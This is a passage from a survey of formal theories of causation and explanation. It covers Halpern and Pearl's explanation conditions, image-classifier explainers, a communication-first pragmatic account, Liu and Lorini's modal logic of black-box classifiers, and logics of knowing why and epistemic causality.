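A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the rest, which are called endogenous variables. A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables, so it serves as a possible world. To find out what would happen if a variable X had the value x, we replace the equation for X with X = x and keep the other equations unchanged. The formula [X ← x]φ means that φ is true after this intervention.

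Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. The model has three main equations:

- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits the bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits it.

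Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. Suzy's throw fails this test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. An actual cause has to pass a weaker test, which allows us to hold some other variables at the values they actually had. X = x is an actual cause of φ in a context if:

- AC1. X = x and φ are both true there.
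- AC2. For some other value x′ of X, and some set W of other variables with actual values w, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ is true there.
- AC3. No smaller part of X = x meets AC2. (X may stand for several variables at once.)

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and it hit. If both rocks had arrived at the same moment, neither throw alone would be an actual cause, but the two together would be.

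### The conditions for an explanation

Halpern revised the definition of explanation in his book *Actual Causality* (2016), and Halpern and Pass use the revised version. Let C be the set of contexts that the recipient considers possible. The proposed explanation e gives values to one or more variables, as in "Suzy threw and Billy threw", and each such value is a conjunct of e. Then e explains φ relative to C if it meets EX1 to EX3, and the explanation is nontrivial if it also meets EX4. (u ⊨ φ means that φ is true in context u.)

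| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EX1(a) | for every u in C with u ⊨ e ∧ φ, some conjunct of e is part of an actual cause of φ in u | Wherever e and φ are both true, e has something to do with causing φ. |
| EX1(b) | u ⊨ [e]φ for every u in C | Making e true would bring about φ in every situation the recipient considers possible. |
| EX2 | no smaller part of e meets EX1(a) and EX1(b) | e contains nothing superfluous. |
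| EX3 | u ⊨ e ∧ φ for some u in C | The recipient considers it possible that e and φ are both true. |
| EX4 | u ⊨ ¬e ∧ φ for some u in C | Knowing φ does not already tell her that e is true. |

The 2005 version numbers the conditions differently and has no counterpart to the revised version's EX1(b). EX1 requires the recipient to know φ, EX2 requires e to be a cause of φ wherever e is true in C, and EX3 bans superfluous parts. EX4 requires the recipient to consider both e and its negation possible, so a fact she already knows can never be an explanation. In the revised version, such a fact can be a trivial explanation.

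Whether a cause explains an event depends on what the recipient of the explanation already knows. Halpern and Pearl describe a forest that burns down if two arsonists both drop matches, or if something else, such as lightning, starts the fire. One match alone is not enough. If both men drop matches and there is no lightning, each match is a cause. But if the recipient thinks that the first man may have acted alone while lightning started the fire, "the first man dropped a match" doesn't explain the fire to her, while "both men dropped matches" does.

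### One broken bottle, three recipients

Halpern and Pass vary the bottle story so that either rock may arrive first or both may arrive together. They compare three epistemic states.

| What the recipient considers possible | What explains the broken bottle |
|---|---|
| Suzy threw alone; or both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first; or both threw and Billy's arrived first | "Suzy and Billy both threw" |
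| Both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first; or both threw and Billy's arrived first | "Suzy and Billy both threw", but only trivially |
| Neither threw, or Suzy alone, or Billy alone, or both threw and the rocks arrived together | "Suzy threw"; also "Billy threw" |

The first recipient already knows that Suzy threw. Her throw isn't an explanation by itself, because it did not cause the break in the context where Billy's rock arrived first. Billy's throw isn't one either, because it did not cause the break in the context where Suzy's rock arrived first. The conjunction of the two throws meets EX1(a), since one of them is an actual cause in each context where both threw. It also meets EX4, because as far as the recipient knows, Suzy may have thrown alone.

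The second recipient knows that both threw, so the conjunction fails EX4. For the third recipient, either throw explains the break on its own, so the conjunction fails EX2. EX1(a) requires only that a throw be part of an actual cause, and Suzy's throw is part of one when both rocks arrive together.

If the first recipient learns that both threw, she is then in the second epistemic state. She knows that one of the throws broke the bottle, but not which one. This is again the difference between K ∃x and ∃x K. The definition therefore accepts some explanations that leave the recipient ignorant of the actual cause. To find out, she would have to learn whose rock hit the bottle first.

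The definition also allows an explanation to be false, as long as the recipient considers it possible. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can add truth as a requirement.

In a structural model, only variables with particular values can be causes. Halpern and Pass extend the definitions to any model in which counterfactuals have truth values. In their version, A is a cause of B if both are true and, for some other true statement D, B would have been false if A had been false and D still true. No statement weaker than A may meet the same condition. A and B can contain "or", "not", beliefs and other counterfactuals, so we could cite a thermostat's false belief that the room is below 21 degrees as a cause of its leaving the heat on.

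Halpern and Pass prove that their definitions of cause and explanation agree with the old ones in structural models, provided that D lists the values of some variables. They have not settled on the right restriction for D, but it needs one, because if D could be any disjunction, anything true would be a cause of B. In one of their examples, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by typing in a secret 100-digit code. On the old definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, since he might have typed the right code. That seems wrong if he didn't know the code.

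### Knowing what an intervention would do

Because contexts serve as possible worlds, EX1(b) amounts to K[e]φ, which means that the recipient knows that making e true would bring about φ. Halpern and Pearl's formulas do not contain K, but *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) adds both knowledge and announcements to the language of interventions.

In their example, Billie is looking at a button and a sprinkler. The sprinkler works if and only if someone pushes the button and a circuit is closed. Billie knows this law, and she can see that nobody has pushed the button and that the sprinkler is off. She can't see the circuit, which is in fact closed.

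- [*push*]*works* is true. If someone pushed the button, the sprinkler would work.
- K[*push*]*works* is false, because the circuit is open in one of the worlds Billie considers possible.
- [*push*][*works*!]K(*closed*) is true. If someone pushed the button and Billie saw the sprinkler working, she would know that the circuit was closed.

Billie learns nothing about the circuit from pushing the button until she looks at the sprinkler. By one axiom of the logic, [e]Kφ ↔ K[e]φ, an agent would know φ after an intervention if and only if she already knows that φ would hold after it. Pushing the button has no effect on the circuit, so [*push*]K(*closed*) is equivalent to K(*closed*), which is false.

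Barbero and colleagues prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all such models. But the agent in these models knows every causal law, so they can't represent someone who knows about Mr Johansson's job but doesn't know that asbestos causes cancer.

### Images as possible worlds

In practice, few explanations meet the conditions without exception, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations. Suppose Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. It may have been cloudy there, in which case she got the tan at a salon. If the recipient assigns a probability of 0.9 to sunny weather, given the tan and the holiday, then the holiday is a partial explanation of the tan with a goodness of 0.9.

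Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply the revised definition, including a partial version, to neural networks that label images. Each pixel is a variable, and the network is the single equation that determines the label from the pixels. If no pixel affects another, a context is an image and the epistemic state C is a set of images. An explanation is then a smallest set of pixels that guarantees the label for every image in C.

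What counts as an explanation depends on C. If C contains every possible image, the chosen pixels must guarantee the label whatever the other pixels are, as in an abductive explanation. According to Chockler and Halpern, most existing explainers meet a weaker standard, in which C contains only the original image and copies of it with parts covered up. These explainers also usually return only one set of pixels, although either a cat's ears and nose or its tail and hind paws might be enough for the label "cat". They also ignore any causal links between pixels.

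It is harder to explain why a label is absent, as when a brain scan is labelled "no tumour". Tumours are rare, so if C reflects the general population, nearly every scan gets this label, and a single pixel can score well as a partial explanation. Chockler and Halpern propose basing C on scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring a goodness close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. They report that no image explainer at the time could explain absence, because these tools rank pixels by importance, and all pixels matter equally for "no tumour".

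*Explaining Image Classifiers* contains definitions, theorems and examples but no experiments, and its remarks about other tools date from January 2024. At least one of those remarks is out of date, because tools are no longer limited to one explanation per picture. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MULTEX, a tool that looks for several explanations and takes C to be the set of all partly covered versions of the picture. The May 2025 version of the paper reports a test on the network ResNet50 with 3,923 photographs from the ImageNet collection. MULTEX found at least two explanations that did not overlap for 92% of the photographs. When each explanation had to keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence, MULTEX did so for 48% of the photographs and an older tool, SAG, for 30%.

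Extra explanations can reveal errors. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Chockler and colleagues found two pieces of the picture that each included part of the racket and were each enough to produce this label, with a confidence of about 0.23. A piece of the player's shorts was also enough, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone given only one explanation could easily have missed that the shorts were enough.

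In these applications, the designer of the tool chooses C, and everyone gets the same explanations. If the definition is taken literally, a person who has seen the picture considers only one image possible, so no set of pixels could meet EX4. Chockler and Halpern leave that condition out. Their version gives a precise account of which parts of a picture are enough for the network's output, but it no longer depends on what the recipient knows.

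### What a helpful speaker would say

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) agree in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that the recipient's epistemic state matters, but argue that Halpern and Pearl build too much into their definition. They raise three objections to the 2005 version.

One problem concerns recipients who are unsure which events are causes. Bob knows that a house caught fire, that its roof was thatched and that there had been a drought. He doesn't know which of these things cause fires. If the thatch was a cause, the natural answer is "the roof was thatched". But Bob considers it possible that only the drought mattered. The definition excludes the answer because it requires the thatch to be a cause in every situation he considers possible. The revised version also excludes it, under EX1(a).

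Halpern and Pearl's more general definition allows an explanation to include causal information such as "thatch helps fires to start". But as Harding and colleagues point out, the explanation must still cite an event that the recipient doesn't already know about. This is also a problem in Mr Johansson's case, because if the recipient knows about his job, no explanation can cite it, even if it adds the missing information that asbestos causes cancer.

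Harding and colleagues also argue that longer explanations are often better. For example, Charlie and Dana both took Bob's milk, and Bob wants to confront whoever took it. The helpful answer names both, but the definition rules it out because either name alone is enough to explain the missing milk. The revised definition also rules it out, since the case is like that of the two rocks that arrive together.

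The remaining objection is that people often explain things by citing what the recipient already knows. Suppose Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross that Bob forgot his birthday. He asks Alice, who says "because you were late". Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since otherwise Alice would have mentioned it. Under the revised version, her answer counts as a trivial explanation. But the revised version can't account for what Bob learns from the answer, because it covers only what is true in the situations he thinks possible, not why Alice chose those words.

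In this alternative, an explanation only has to cite an actual cause of something true. The rest of the account is a model of conversation with three agents. A literal listener believes only what he hears. A speaker chooses the message that would most help this listener make a decision, after a penalty for length and obscurity. A pragmatic listener then works out why the speaker chose that message. The goodness of an explanation is how much it raises the reward that the pragmatic listener can expect from his decision.

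Suppose Bob has to decide whether to apologise just for being late or for the birthday too. The right choice earns him 1 and the wrong one −1. He thinks each is equally likely to be right, so his expected payoff is 0. The birthday didn't matter, and Alice says "because you were late". A literal listener learns nothing from this and still expects 0. If the birthday had mattered, a helpful speaker would have mentioned it, because that would have led even a literal listener to the right choice. A pragmatic listener therefore infers that the birthday didn't matter, apologises only for being late and earns 1. The goodness of Alice's explanation is 1 − 0 = 1.

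Goodness in this sense differs from the goodness of a partial explanation. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of their paper, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard object that an explanation can score 1 on Halpern and Pearl's measure however unlikely it is. For example, "A meteorite set the forest on fire" could score 1, because the measure is calculated only over the situations in which there was a meteorite. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge the tension between an explanation's goodness and its probability but do not resolve it.

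Work on the communication-first account has so far produced definitions and calculations for small examples, but no new tests on people. Some of the calculations match earlier experiments, which found that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs two causes, and the usual one when either cause alone would have been enough.

An AI system that followed this account would need a model of the recipient's goals as well as her knowledge. When the speaker doesn't know these goals, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change outcomes of the same kind. The listener picks one variable to change, and scores whenever changing it would alter the outcome. This assumption seems reasonable for a rejected loan applicant, who probably wants to know what to change before she applies again. It fits an auditor less well, since he may only want to know whether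 the decision was lawful.

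## Treating an opaque classifier as a set of possible classifiers

A rejected loan applicant usually knows her own income and employment but not the lender's rule. The lender's program discussed earlier had the rule but lacked some of the applicant's features. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, represent the applicant's position by the set of all classifiers compatible with what she knows. These classifiers serve as possible worlds, and she knows whatever is true under all of them. On this account, any classifier is a black box to someone who considers more than one classifier possible.

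### One formula describes one classifier

In the main example, a program accepts or rejects conference papers based on whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous (which the conference requires). The propositional formula *anonymous* ∧ (*original* ∨ *clear*) determines the decision for each of the sixteen possible kinds of paper, so it completely describes one classifier and no other. An author who knows only part of the rule cannot write down such a formula.

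Suppose she knows three things about the program:

1. It accepts papers that have all four qualities.
2. If it accepts a paper, it also accepts any paper with the same qualities and at least one more.
3. It rejects every paper that is not anonymous.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide sixteen kinds of paper into accepted and rejected, and nineteen of them meet these constraints. (The third constraint fixes the outcome for the eight kinds that are not anonymous. Twenty ways of dividing the other eight satisfy the second constraint, and the first rules out the one that rejects everything.) The program is a black box to the author because she cannot tell which of the nineteen it uses.

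Propositional logic could describe the nineteen classifiers together with a separate variable for the decision on each kind of paper, but every additional feature would double the number of variables.

### Inputs in one direction, classifiers in the other

A multi-classifier model is a pair (S, Φ):

- S is a set of possible inputs, as in the earlier model of the lender's program.
- Φ is a set of classifiers, which are functions from S to a finite set of decisions.

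Formulas are true or false at a pair (s, f), where s is the actual input and f is the actual classifier. A feature is true at (s, f) if s has it, and t(d) is true if f(s) = d. There are two operators:

- □I φ is true at (s, f) if and only if φ is true at (s′, f) for every input s′ in S.
- K φ is true at (s, f) if and only if φ is true at (s, f′) for every classifier f′ in Φ. (Liu and Lorini write this operator as □F.)

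One can picture the model as a grid. Here is part of it, with two of the nineteen classifiers. Classifier f₁ accepts a paper if it is anonymous and either original or clear, and f₂ accepts one if it is anonymous and significant.

| Qualities of the paper | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| significant, original, anonymous (s₁) | accept | accept |
| original, anonymous | accept | reject |
| significant, anonymous | reject | accept |
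| anonymous | reject | reject |
| significant, original, clear | reject | reject |

We evaluate □I down a column and K along a row. The author's third piece of knowledge needs both operators: K □I(¬*anonymous* → t(reject)). This means that every classifier she considers possible rejects every paper that is not anonymous. We could also write □I before K, because the order of the two operators makes no difference.

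The author knows the features of her own paper because they are the same throughout its row, and she is uncertain only about the classifier. For every feature p, both p → K p and ¬p → K ¬p are true in all multi-classifier models.

### Objective and subjective explanations

To define explanations, we need to hold some features fixed while the others vary. For a finite set of features X, the formula [X]φ is true at (s, f) when φ is true at (s′, f) for every input s′ that agrees with s on the features in X. The formula ⟨X⟩φ is true at (s, f) when φ is true at (s′, f) for at least one such s′. Both abbreviate longer formulas that use □I.

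A term λ is a conjunction of features or their negations, such as *original* ∧ *anonymous*, and Atm(λ) is the set of features that occur in it. A prime implicant of a decision is a term that guarantees the decision and would no longer do so if we left out any part of it:

PImp(λ, d) = □I(λ → (t(d) ∧ ⋀ₚ ⟨Atm(λ) \ {p}⟩¬t(d)))

The symbol ⋀ₚ forms a conjunction with one member for each feature p in λ. Each member means that some input gets a different decision if we hold the rest of λ fixed and let p and the features outside λ vary.

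A prime implicant is a fact about the classifier as a whole. An abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the actual input:

AXp(λ, d) = λ ∧ PImp(λ, d)

Both notions are objective because their truth does not depend on what anyone knows. Liu and Lorini add the knowledge operator to get the subjective versions.

| | About the classifier as a whole | About the actual input |
|---|---|---|
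| Objective | PImp(λ, d) | AXp(λ, d) |
| Subjective | SubPImp(λ, d) = K PImp(λ, d) | SubAXp(λ, d) = K AXp(λ, d) |

### Why the author cannot explain the acceptance

The author's paper s₁ is significant, original and anonymous, but not clear. Suppose that f₁ is the actual classifier. Then *original* ∧ *anonymous* explains the acceptance, for these reasons:

- f₁ accepts every paper that is original and anonymous, so the term is sufficient.
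- f₁ rejects an anonymous paper that is neither original nor clear, so we cannot leave out *original*.
- f₁ rejects an original paper that is not anonymous, so we cannot leave out *anonymous*.

*Clear* ∧ *anonymous* is also a prime implicant of acceptance under f₁. It does not explain this acceptance, because s₁ is not clear.

Under f₂, the same reasoning shows that *significant* ∧ *anonymous* explains the acceptance. *Original* ∧ *anonymous* does not, since f₂ rejects papers that have only those two qualities. *Significant* ∧ *anonymous* also does not explain it under f₁. The longer term *significant* ∧ *original* ∧ *anonymous* is sufficient under both classifiers, but under each one it contains a superfluous feature. No term is an abductive explanation under both, so SubAXp(λ, accept) is false for every λ.

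Another, simpler reason the author has no explanation in this example is that she doesn't know what the decision is, since five of the nineteen classifiers reject s₁. Even if she learned that the program accepted her paper, she still wouldn't have an explanation, because the fourteen remaining classifiers differ on what explains the acceptance.

| What explains the acceptance of s₁ | Number of classifiers |
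|---|---|
| *anonymous* | 1 |
| *original* ∧ *anonymous* | 3 |
| *significant* ∧ *anonymous* | 3 |
| *original* ∧ *anonymous*, and separately *significant* ∧ *anonymous* | 2 |
| *significant* ∧ *original* ∧ *anonymous* | 5 |

She then knows that the acceptance has an abductive explanation, but she does not know what any such explanation is. She is in the same position as Anna was before Ben told her why he was late.

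This cannot happen with a white box, a classifier the agent fully knows. If there are finitely many inputs, every decision of a white box has an abductive explanation. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, call this the "principle of sufficient reason", after Spinoza, and use the paper-selection example to show that it fails for black boxes.

The author does know something about rejections. Breaking anonymity is enough for rejection under all nineteen classifiers, and under none of them does the program reject everything, so SubPImp(¬*anonymous*, reject) is true. (Liu and Lorini print SubAXp here, which would be false of s₁ because s₁ is anonymous.)

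Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a minimal set of features. Once the author hears of the acceptance, she knows that being significant, original and anonymous is enough, but not whether all three qualities were necessary. SubAXp requires the term to be minimal under every classifier she considers possible. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation is more lenient, because a part is superfluous only if the rest would still meet the conditions across the whole epistemic state. If we treated classifiers the same way, "it was significant, original and anonymous" would explain the acceptance to the author, because she does not know of any smaller set that is enough. Anyone who knew a decision would then also know an explanation for it, at least with finitely many features. The drawback is that the explanation might include a feature that made no difference, as significance makes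 none under f₁.

### Discarding classifiers

To model how an agent learns about a black box, Liu and Lorini add a dynamic operator. The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ is true after we discard every classifier that violates φ for at least one input. More exactly, it is true at (s, f) if and only if either □I φ is false there, or ψ is true at (s, f) in the model (S, Φ′), where

Φ′ = {f′ ∈ Φ : φ is true at (s′, f′) for every s′ in S}.

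A public announcement deletes individual worlds, which here would mean deleting single cells of the grid. The new operator deletes whole columns and leaves all the inputs in place, so a formula for news about a single decision has to specify the input. If the author hears that the program accepted her paper, we write [(*significant* ∧ *original* ∧ ¬*clear* ∧ *anonymous*) → t(accept)], which leaves the fourteen classifiers in the table. Writing only [t(accept)] would discard every classifier that rejects any paper at all.

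Suppose instead that the author learns that being original and anonymous is enough for acceptance. This discards f₂ and twelve others. Liu and Lorini show that the following formula is then true at (s₁, f₁), where ⋁ means that at least one λ fits:

[(*original* ∧ *anonymous*) → t(accept)] K ⋁ AXp(λ, accept), for terms λ that are part of *original* ∧ *anonymous*

The author now knows that the explanation lies in these two features, but not whether it is both of them or only one. Under five of the six remaining classifiers, the two features together explain the acceptance. The sixth accepts every anonymous paper, so under that classifier anonymity alone explains the acceptance.

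If the author hears that the program rejected somebody else's anonymous paper, she can rule out the sixth classifier, and SubAXp(*original* ∧ *anonymous*, accept) becomes true. She then knows that this explanation is correct, though it may not be the only one, since *significant* ∧ *anonymous* is also an explanation under two of the five remaining classifiers.

### Learning that a lender is biased

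Lorini (2022), in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, gives an example in which news of discrimination provides the explanation. Bob earns more than €3,000 a month but has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen. A lender's program refuses him a loan. He knows that the program lends to everyone with a permanent job and refuses everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a good salary. He does not know how it treats EU citizens who have a good salary but no permanent job, so he considers two classifiers possible.

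| Classifier | Who gets a loan | What explains Bob's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ (actual) | anyone with a permanent job; also EU citizens with a good salary | no permanent job and no EU citizenship |
| g₂ | anyone with a permanent job | no permanent job |

Bob knows the decision but has no subjective abductive explanation for it, because lacking a permanent job is not sufficient for refusal under g₁ and mentioning citizenship is superfluous under g₂. He then learns that the classifier is biased, meaning that changing only citizenship would change the decision for at least one applicant. He could have learned this from an audit of the program that did not examine his application. Since g₂ does not depend on citizenship, only g₁ remains possible. Bob now knows that the lender refused him because he had neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship.

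Bob already knew a contrastive explanation of the refusal when he did not yet know any abductive one. Under both classifiers, he would have got the loan if he had had a permanent job, so by definition the lack of a permanent job is a contrastive explanation under both. (Liu and Lorini note that all their notions of explanation can be extended to black boxes.) That may be all Bob needs if he only wants to know how to get a loan, but he needs to know about the bias if he wants to complain about discrimination.

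The example works neatly because Bob had narrowed the possibilities to two. In the paper-selection case, which had nineteen possible classifiers, one new general fact about the program was not enough.

### Explaining from a sample of decisions

In practice, people often learn about a classifier from a sample of its decisions. Amgoud, Lorini and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion*, report an impossibility theorem about tools that do this. If a tool sees only some of the possible inputs and gives prime implicants as explanations, it cannot guarantee both of the following:

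- Every decision has an explanation.
- Explanations of two different decisions never fit the same input.

Amgoud and colleagues use a sample of seven cases to show how explanations drawn from a sample can conflict. Each case records whether someone has a vacation, a concert, a meeting or an exhibition, and whether they go hiking. In the sample, nobody without a vacation goes hiking, and everybody without a meeting does. A tool that generalizes from the sample will explain not hiking by "no vacation" and hiking by "no meeting". But if a person had neither a vacation nor a meeting, both explanations would apply, and they support opposite predictions. Amgoud and colleagues see this as a limit of LIME and Anchors, two widely used tools that explain individual decisions by querying a classifier on selected inputs.

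In the logic of black boxes, subjective explanations cannot conflict, because whatever an agent knows is true of the actual classifier. But they may not exist. The four input features have sixteen possible combinations, and the sample leaves nine of them open, so 2⁹ = 512 classifiers agree with it. All 512 predict that someone with a meeting and no vacation stays at home, whatever concerts or exhibitions there are, but under some of them the meeting alone is enough. An agent who has seen only the sample therefore knows that the two features together are sufficient, but does not know an abductive explanation, which must be minimal. Having no explanation seems better than having conflicting ones if somebody is going to act on them, though a tool that often returned nothing would not be much use either.

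### What the theorems establish

Liu and Lorini call their system PLC, for "product modal logic of binary-input classifiers". It is a product logic because its worlds are pairs, with one operator for each coordinate. Its axioms are the S5 axioms for both operators and the following.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| K □I φ ↔ □I K φ | The order of the operators makes no difference. |
| t(d) for at least one d; t(d) → ¬t(d′) if d ≠ d′ | Every input gets exactly one decision. |
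| p → K p; ¬p → K ¬p | The agent knows the features of the actual input. |
| (δ ∧ t(d)) → □I(δ → t(d)), where δ lists the value of every feature | The same input always gets the same decision. |

Liu and Lorini prove that with finitely many features, these axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all multi-classifier models. With infinitely many features, no finite formula can list the value of every feature, so they drop the last axiom and prove that the remaining ones are complete. Completeness holds because any formula mentions only finitely many features, and two inputs that agree on all of those can still differ on another. The dynamic operator needs no new models. Its axioms translate every formula that contains it into an equivalent formula without it.

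They also study how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true somewhere in some model. For a fixed, finite set of features, the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula. This result has limited practical value because their proof checks the formula in each of the finitely many models, and four features and two decisions already give about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ sets of classifiers to consider.

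With infinitely many features, the problem is in NEXPTIME, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the formula. Lorini listed the exact complexity as an open question in November 2022. A year later, Amgoud and colleagues reported that the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time. The corresponding problem for white boxes is NP-complete, so it is probably much easier.

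A narrower question, which matters more for explanation, is whether there is any term that a person knows explains a particular decision, given a list of what she knows about the classifier. Liu and Lorini formulate this as a model-checking problem to find out how much a person must know to verify an explanation. A program could use it to test whether a planned disclosure would leave a rejected applicant with an explanation or merely with fewer classifiers to consider.

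These results are definitions, theorems and small worked examples. Liu and Lorini did not apply the logic to a trained classifier or test it on people. The logic allows more than two decisions, but features must be binary, so income has to be expressed as a yes-or-no feature such as "over €3,000 a month". The agent is also logically omniscient, so the author automatically knows everything that the nineteen classifiers have in common.

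### Later extensions

Lorini sketches a way to add obligations by ranking the classifiers in Φ from worse to better. A statement is obligatory if it is true of some classifier in Φ and of every classifier in Φ that is at least as good. If g₂ ranks above g₁, then the lender's program ought not to be biased, even though it is. But this approach does not yet work with the dynamic operator. When Bob learns that the program is biased, he discards g₂, the only unbiased classifier, and the obligation disappears. To keep the obligation, the ranking would have to include classifiers that the agent has ruled out.

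Other work applies classifier models to law. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses the white-box logic to represent reasoning from precedents. It assumes that courts have already decided every possible situation. *Inferring New Classifications in Legal Case-Based Reasoning* (Di Florio, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. A set of precedents with gaps is much like a black box, since several classifiers agree with all the decided cases. The 2023 paper assigns plausible outcomes to the undecided cases step by step, rather than keeping all of these classifiers as possibilities. At each step, it checks whether a feature consistently favours one side, favours neither, or favours different sides in different cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) extends the approach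 to time and the jurisdictions of courts.

PLC's most important gap for explainable AI is that it has only one agent. It can describe what the applicant knows, but not a lender who knows the rule, knows that the applicant doesn't, and chooses what to tell her. Liu and Lorini planned to give each agent a separate relation between classifiers. Amgoud and colleagues later outlined a version with two agents who each have a belief base and a partial explanation of the same decision, and who improve their explanations by exchanging information. *Emiliano Lorini*, an online bibliography of Lorini's work up to 2025, lists a 2024 paper on the complexity of reasoning about classifiers, but no title that mentions a multi-agent logic of black boxes.

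## Explainability as a guarantee that people come to know why

The logic of black boxes describes what one person knows about one classifier. A regulator or designer may want a guarantee that whenever a system turns anyone down, that person comes to know why. Stating this guarantee precisely requires a formula for "she knows why" and a definition of the causes she has to know. Checking it requires an algorithm that covers every possible run of the system. Researchers now have all of these for small systems. They can guarantee that people receive enough information to work out the cause, but not that anyone will work it out.

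### An operator for knowing why

Xu and colleagues add an operator Ky, "the agent knows why", to epistemic logic. They adapt its semantics from justification logic, which Artemov proposed and in which t:p means that t justifies p. Justifications combine: if t justifies p → q and s justifies p, then t·s justifies q. Xu and colleagues let t stand for an explanation instead. Their models contain a set of explanations and a function that specifies which of them explain which formulas at which worlds. Ky p is true at a world w if and only if:

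- K p is true at w, and
- some single explanation t explains p at every world that the agent cannot tell apart from w.

This is roughly K p ∧ ∃t K(t:p). The quantifier comes before the second K, as it did in the example where Anna knew which mishap had made Ben late.

Ky obeys fewer principles than K. Anyone who knows p and knows q also knows p ∧ q, but someone can know why p and know why q without knowing why p ∧ q. In the example from *A Logic of Knowing Why*, quantum mechanics explains what happens at very small scales and general relativity explains what happens at very large ones, but putting the two theories together does not produce a theory of everything. The inference fails in the formal models because nothing guarantees that an explanation of p and an explanation of q combine into an explanation of both.

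A modeller can restore the inference by including p → (q → (p ∧ q)) in the model's list of self-evident tautologies. Every agent knows why the tautologies on this list hold, and combining the explanation of this one with an explanation of p, and then with one of q, gives an explanation of p ∧ q. Agents also know all the other tautologies but need not know why they hold, so Ky avoids part of the problem of logical omniscience.

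Knowing why something is so also differs from knowing why one knows it. Someone who has seen a broken window knows why she knows it is broken, but may not know what broke it. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the principle K p → p off the list of self-evident truths. Otherwise, anyone who knew why she knew p would also know why p.

They also drop an operation that is standard in justification logic, where s + t justifies whatever either s or t justifies. If explanations worked like this, "breakdown + puncture" would explain Ben's lateness in both of the worlds Anna considers possible, and she would know why he was late before he told her anything.

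A message can reveal an explanation without stating it, as the news of the lender's bias did for Bob. If Anna hears that every train ran on time today, she knows that Ben had a puncture. A model in Pischke (2017), *Dynamic Extensions for the Logic of Knowing Why with Public Announcements*, has the same form. Fact p has one explanation in the first world and another in the second, and q is true only in the first. Announcing q in the first world turns K p into Ky p. In ordinary epistemic logic, every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them. Pischke shows that this fails for Ky, because no formula without announcements is equivalent to [q!]Ky p.

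All this work leaves open what an explanation is. Xu and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether explanations are causes, laws of nature or something else. Nobody can check whether a real system lets its users know why until the explanations that count are specified.

### Learning a cause by acting and sensing

One way to specify them is to look for causes among the actions in a story. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) does this in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. It uses a definition of cause that works backwards from the effect. The last link in the causal chain is the action that made the effect true, provided the effect stayed true from then on. One then asks what had to hold for that action to be possible and to have this effect, finds the action that made this condition true,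 and repeats the step until reaching the beginning of the story.

In their example, a driverless car has a system for avoiding collisions when it turns. A hacker can corrupt this system, and turning while it is corrupt damages the car. The car drives to junction J and turns, a hacker attacks it, and it drives to junction K and turns again. The car is now damaged. It did not know at the start whether the system was corrupt, so it considers two stories possible.

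| | System sound at the start (actual) | System already corrupt at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at J | no effect | damages the car |
| Hack | corrupts the system | changes nothing |
| Turn at K | damages the car | changes nothing |
| Causal chain | drive to J, hack, drive to K, turn at K | drive to J, turn at J |

The drives belong to the chains because a car has to be at a junction to turn there. An agent knows the causal chain if the same actions form the chain in every situation the agent considers possible. Khan and Soutchanski prove that the car does not know the chain, even though it knows every action that took place and that it is damaged.

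*Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) builds causes into the logical language, so that agents can reason about what they and others know about causes. The agents can also perform sensing actions, which change only what an agent knows. These actions can help an agent discover a cause, and they can also be causes themselves, for example of somebody learning the PIN of a bank card.

The timing of an agent's sensing matters as much as what it senses. If the car inspects itself after the second turn, it learns nothing about the cause, because in both stories it is by then damaged and its collision system is corrupt. An inspection between the two turns would have revealed the cause.

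An agent can also lose knowledge by acting if it does not see the outcome. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) describes a robot that knows that one of two locations is risky, but not which. Moving to the risky one may leave the robot vulnerable. The robot knows at first that it is not vulnerable, but no longer knows this after moving to either location. If it then senses that it is vulnerable, it knows that this location is the risky one, and therefore that its own move was the cause. If it senses that it is not vulnerable, it still does not know which location is risky, because it could have moved to the risky one without becoming vulnerable.

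These agents find out causes by investigating. A rejected applicant can rarely do that, and depends on what the system lets her see.

### From explanations to a requirement on the system

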